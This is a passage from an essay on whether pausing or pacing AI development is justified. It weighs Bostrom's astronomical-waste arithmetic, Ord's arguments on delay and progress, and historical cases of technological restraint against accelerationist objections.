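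Bostrom's conclusion is less clear-cut for people who think we have duties only to those who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, if nobody alive today will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction is a tragedy on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't outrank everything else. If there is even a 1 percent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to benefit, they have an enormous amount to gain from speed as well as from safety. His 2026 models develop this second possibility, which can justify haste for the sake of people alive now rather than the trillions not yet born.

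### A ten-year pause

Suppose that a worldwide pause on AI delayed the settlement of space by ten years and lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. On Bostrom's smaller estimate, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Over a billion years, with lifetimes of a century, that comes to 10³⁰ lives. A ten-year delay loses 10²² of them. The lower risk saves 1 percent of 10³⁰ on average, or 10²⁸, which is a million times as many. The pause would save as many lives as it lost even if it lowered the risk by only one chance in 100 million.

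This example assumes that a ten-year pause delays settlement by ten years, which overstates the loss if rockets and factories set the pace. It also assumes that humanity fills the supercluster all at once. Settlers would actually spread outwards, and a civilisation that started late would miss its final years, when it would have been largest. If the settled region grew steadily in all directions for the whole billion years, the pause would still only have to lower the risk by one in 25 million to break even.

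The expansion of the universe adds slightly to the loss. Distant galaxies are moving away so fast that a spacecraft launched today could never reach them, even at close to the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the part of the universe that we can observe from the smaller part that we could still affect, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates that this smaller part shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. That is about four galaxies a year, so a ten-year pause would put about 40 galaxies, with some two trillion stars, out of reach. An accelerationist could reasonably find that horrifying, but extinction would lose all 20 billion galaxies, so a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 500 million would make up for the 40.

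By the same arithmetic, a pause that raised the risk of catastrophe even slightly would be a terrible mistake. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume "in a worse position later on". That could happen if a less careful country had taken the lead, or if research had moved into secret military programmes. If resuming in that position raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, the added risk would do a hundred times as much harm as the ten lost years. On Bostrom's premises, the length of a slowdown matters far less than its effect on the chance of catastrophe.

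A pause also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI. The natural risks are small. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, and if natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of surviving that long. So ten more years probably add less than 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction from natural causes. That could be up to ten thousand times the loss from wasted starlight, but it is at most a hundredth of the one-percentage-point reduction in risk in the example. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are more serious. If advanced AI would end those dangers soon after it arrived, then on Bostrom's premises the strongest objection to a pause would be that it prolonged them. Accelerationists rarely make this argument in detail, perhaps because they would then have to compare the risks that AI removes with those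 it creates.

### How long a future is at stake

Ord gives a more general way to make these comparisons in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He imagines a graph of the value humanity achieves each year, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If every year is worth about the same, a ten-year delay loses ten years' worth of area, while a catastrophe loses all the area that remains. To make up for a ten-year delay, the risk of catastrophe would therefore have to fall by ten divided by the number of years humanity could otherwise expect.

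| Expected length of humanity's future | Cut in risk that makes up for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 1 million years (a typical species' lifespan) | 0.001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 1 percentage point |

The last row applies if danger never goes away. If humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about 1,000 years. Bostrom's conclusion therefore also depends on an assumption his 2003 paper doesn't discuss, that a civilisation that survives the next few centuries will be much safer afterwards. That may be true of a civilisation spread over many stars. But an accelerationist who denied this assumption to make delay matter more would also have to give up the cosmic future, because a civilisation that lasts 1,000 years won't settle the galaxy.

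Discounting the future at 1 percent a year means that a ten-year delay removes almost a tenth of its value. To be worthwhile, a pause would then have to raise humanity's chance of survival substantially, say from 80 to 89 percent. But at that rate, a trillion lives 3,000 years from now count for less than one life today, and light takes about 100 million years to cross the Virgo Supercluster. Someone who discounts enough for ten years to matter therefore has almost no reason to care about the galaxies. Ord rejects discounting, partly because experiments suggest that people don't much mind when a benefit arrives if it goes to someone else, such as a future generation.

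His graph measures only value and, as he says, doesn't account for personal freedom or rules that we should never break. Accelerationists who think governments have no right to stop people building software could accept every number in the table and still oppose a pause.

### Whether sooner is better at all

Bostrom thought that an earlier start was good but much less important than safety. Ord later questioned whether it is good at all in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, from science to moral norms, one year ahead. If life keeps improving, people in every later year are better off than they would have been. This is the usual economic argument for progress, and it works if progress goes on for ever. But humanity will end one day, and the value of being a year ahead depends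 on what ends it.

If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when its last star burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the much higher final quality. If humanity is destroyed by something it invents, the same advance also brings the invention, and so the end, forward by a year. Humanity reaches the good years sooner but gets no extra ones, and it loses the year it skipped. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better and better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

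A year's delay loses one of humanity's best years if the stars determine when humanity ends, but it adds a year and loses nothing if a dangerous technology does. Someone who thinks AI itself is the most likely cause of human extinction should therefore count the extra time as a benefit, even if it didn't lower the risk. Ord doesn't claim to know how humanity will end. He calls himself an advocate of progress who found a gap in the case for it and hopes somebody will close it.

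Other work, such as making vaccines and writing laws, could also continue during an AI slowdown. Ord calls changing the order of progress "differential progress", and suggests that it might make sense to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some technology. This doesn't address the worry that slowing AI would slow all other progress.

Ord does not rebut the accelerationist argument that progress may be fragile and need protecting. The Forethought essay accepts that progress may be better than stasis, and that if progress is fragile we should protect it, whatever the value of having it a year sooner. The argument against a slowdown is much stronger if a slowdown might stop progress altogether than if it would only delay it.

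### What accelerationists mean by squandering

The term "astronomical waste" has the same ambiguity. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, people who use the phrase to argue for longtermism usually mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, or expands badly. Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late. The entry suggests keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay and calling the larger loss "astronomical stakes".

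Accelerationists make both kinds of claim. Verdon relies on a version of Bostrom's premises when he appeals to his responsibility to future people. On those premises, each year of delay loses an immense number of lives, but a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth far more than a year. If Verdon counts trillions of unborn people when he opposes a six-week delay, he must also count them when he considers the risk of extinction.

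Most of what he says about a slowdown, though, concerns a permanently lost future, as on his stagnant Earth under a world government. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers this loss because it includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if nobody dies. So an accelerationist who fears permanent stagnation and a safety advocate who fears extinction both want to prevent an existential catastrophe, but they disagree about which policy makes one more likely.

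That disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent without a pause and 5 percent with one. If permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1 percent and a pause would halve it, that threshold falls to about 0.05 percent. Two people with the same values could therefore end up on opposite sides. Verdon thinks society is too chaotic for anybody to estimate the probability of an AI disaster, but if he is right, nobody can estimate the probability that a pause would become permanent either.

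In this calculation, stagnation counts as a lost future only if it is permanent. Ten thousand years without growth would be miserable for the people who lived through it, but if humanity survived and recovered, the stagnation would take only 0.001 percent off a billion-year future.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord do not discuss future people or how many there could be. They want energy from beyond the solar system to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence", which is a concern about survival. They also warn that keeping civilisation in its current state would forgo huge potential benefits. Both are objections to stopping rather than to delay. But their main aim is to promote adaptation and growth because they think the universe favours them. If growth is good in itself, slowing it is bad whether or not anybody would have lived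 in the galaxies. The case against a slowdown would then rest on the thermodynamic argument, or some other reason to value growth for its own sake, instead of Bostrom's premises.

Valuing growth for itself also leads to Bostrom's conclusion, if what matters is the total over time. His arithmetic works equally well with energy in place of people. A civilisation that reaches Type II ten years late loses ten years' worth of energy, while one that destroys itself on the way captures none after that. Anyone who wants the greatest total energy use, intelligence or knowledge should therefore care as much about avoiding catastrophe as someone who wants the greatest number of happy lives. The exception is someone who expects AI to keep growing without us and doesn't mind, which is why succession matters so much to this dispute.

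Andreessen and Barnett point to a different harm from delay, the deaths of people alive now whom AI might have saved. That harm does not depend on humanity ever leaving Earth.

### Do temporary restraints become permanent?

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people who slow AI down for a while would ever speed it up again. Governments and scientists have held back other technologies, with very different results.

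In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer virus or a toxin gene might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work go ahead, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous experiments. The riskiest experiments they allowed had to use, among other precautions, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

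The moratorium ended quickly because the people who had asked for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. They also had a fairly clear question, whether altered microbes would escape and do harm, and ways to test it. Some of the people asking for restraint on AI are likewise building the technology. But evidence that one AI model is safe is a weaker guide to a more capable successor than evidence about one strain of bacteria is to the next experiment with that strain, so researchers might find it much harder to agree on when to resume.

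American nuclear power is the example that should worry accelerationists most, especially because they want fission to power the next step up the Kardashev scale. Nobody announced a permanent halt to reactor construction. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and builders had to redesign reactors during construction as safety rules changed. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on public health, but it turned many people against the industry. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, and regulators did not authorise a new one until 2012. The two resulting reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

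So restraint can last for decades without anyone deciding that it should. But restraint didn't stop nuclear power everywhere. France built more than 50 reactors and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, and China is building dozens. Utilities in the United States could also burn coal and gas, so they lost little by giving up on reactors. A company that gave up on advanced AI would have no comparable substitute, and its competitors would take its customers. That makes a lasting halt less likely for AI than it was for reactors. But the largest AI systems, like reactors, now need big, conspicuous buildings and vast amounts of power, which makes them easier to license and to stop.

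Human cloning is the clearest example of a restraint that was meant to be temporary but never ended. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission then recommended a legal ban that Congress would have to review after three to five years. Congress never passed one, but dozens of other countries did, and nobody is known to have cloned a baby since. Dolly took 277 attempts, and the thought of as many failures with human babies horrified people. The restraint has lasted even though the technique has improved, with Chinese scientists cloning monkeys in 2018.

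The restraint on human cloning spread around the world without a world government, which counts against Verdon's claim that a lasting global halt would require one. But it was easy to keep because hardly anybody wanted to clone people. A cloned child brings no profit or military advantage, and takes as long to grow up as any other. Countries and companies expect enormous advantages from AI, so a ban would face constant pressure to end it or cheat, and a permanent one would probably need much harsher enforcement than the ban on cloning has.

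These cases suggest that demand is the best protection against a temporary limit becoming permanent, unless the limit's enforcers become so powerful that demand no longer matters. Verdon's world government would be one such exception. It is possible, but it would require very advanced AI and a great concentration of power, and a race to build AI could produce both just as a pause could. A six-week training delay gives nobody that kind of control. A worldwide agreement to monitor every large data centre would come closer, so its supporters have reason to say who could end it and how.

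### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some people who want advanced AI as much as any accelerationist still favour slowing it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) gives his view in a subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He is adapting a saying from military training, "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", which means that soldiers who move deliberately make fewer mistakes and so finish sooner than those who rush.

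The history of nuclear power gives this idea some support. Three Mile Island caused no identifiable injuries, yet it helped hold back the industry for a generation. An AI accident that killed thousands of people would probably lead to much harsher rules than any bill now before Congress. If so, an accelerationist who wants the most AI in 2050 might accept limits in 2027 that make such an accident less likely. Leicht, who doesn't write as an accelerationist, expects the US government to try to control the pace of AI soon, because of either very fast progress or repeated harmful incidents. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then, which suggests that refusing to discuss any limits might lead to worse ones.

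Rao doesn't rely on the arithmetic of future lives, and he distrusts people who do. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), published four days after his case for pacing, criticises a network he calls the "EA formation", which includes effective altruists, longtermists and parts of the AI industry. He thinks its members are good at expressing doubt inside a model, such as whether to be 60 or 80 percent sure of something, but bad at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about what has value and "which futures matter". This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's calculation, because halving or doubling any of his numbers changes little, while the whole result depends on the assumption that unborn lives add up. Rao's position is evidence that someone can want AI to advance quickly, reject longtermism and still favour pacing.

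Safety advocates also want to slow AI, but few of them expect a slowdown to make it arrive sooner. In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a certain capability level. Their purpose is to reduce existential risk. They also answer the objection that a country that slows down will fall behind. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. The US would still lose some of its lead, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

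Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a sharper objection to accelerationists in August, before Rao's essay appeared. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that opponents of pacing want AI to go "fast" but imagine a speed that is "not all that fast", though extremely fast by historical standards. He thinks people who expect much more progress than that have to put keeping control ahead of everything else. If he is right, Rao's slogan works for ordinary technologies, where people learn from the mistakes that slow them down, but not for one that might soon be beyond anybody's control, because a smoother path to superintelligence doesn't help if nobody can control it.

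Mowshowitz also agrees with Verdon that pacing means giving some group of people a way to steer the future, and that there are good reasons to worry about this. But he wants to work out the best way to do it, because he thinks the alternative is to lose human control entirely. Verdon would say that this is how a temporary measure turns into tyranny. Neither has shown how likely the outcome he fears is.

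Safety advocates also disagree about how much time they need. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. This matters for the fear of a permanent halt because it sets a condition for ending the pause.

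Larsen and Dean (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would limit the share of computing power that AI companies use to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking that share. In their example, a company cuts it from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses more computing power for serving customers and for safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Existing AI would be available to more people in the meantime, so the plan would do little to slow whatever good today's models can do.

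Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up "a more durable policy regime". This gives accelerationists some reason to suspect that a short delay is meant to lead to a longer one. But Lifland and colleagues define pacing as control over when people develop a capability, not whether they ever do. A law could reflect that difference by specifying what evidence would lift its limits and expiring unless legislators renewed it. Accelerationists who fear only a permanent halt could ask for those terms instead of opposing every limit.
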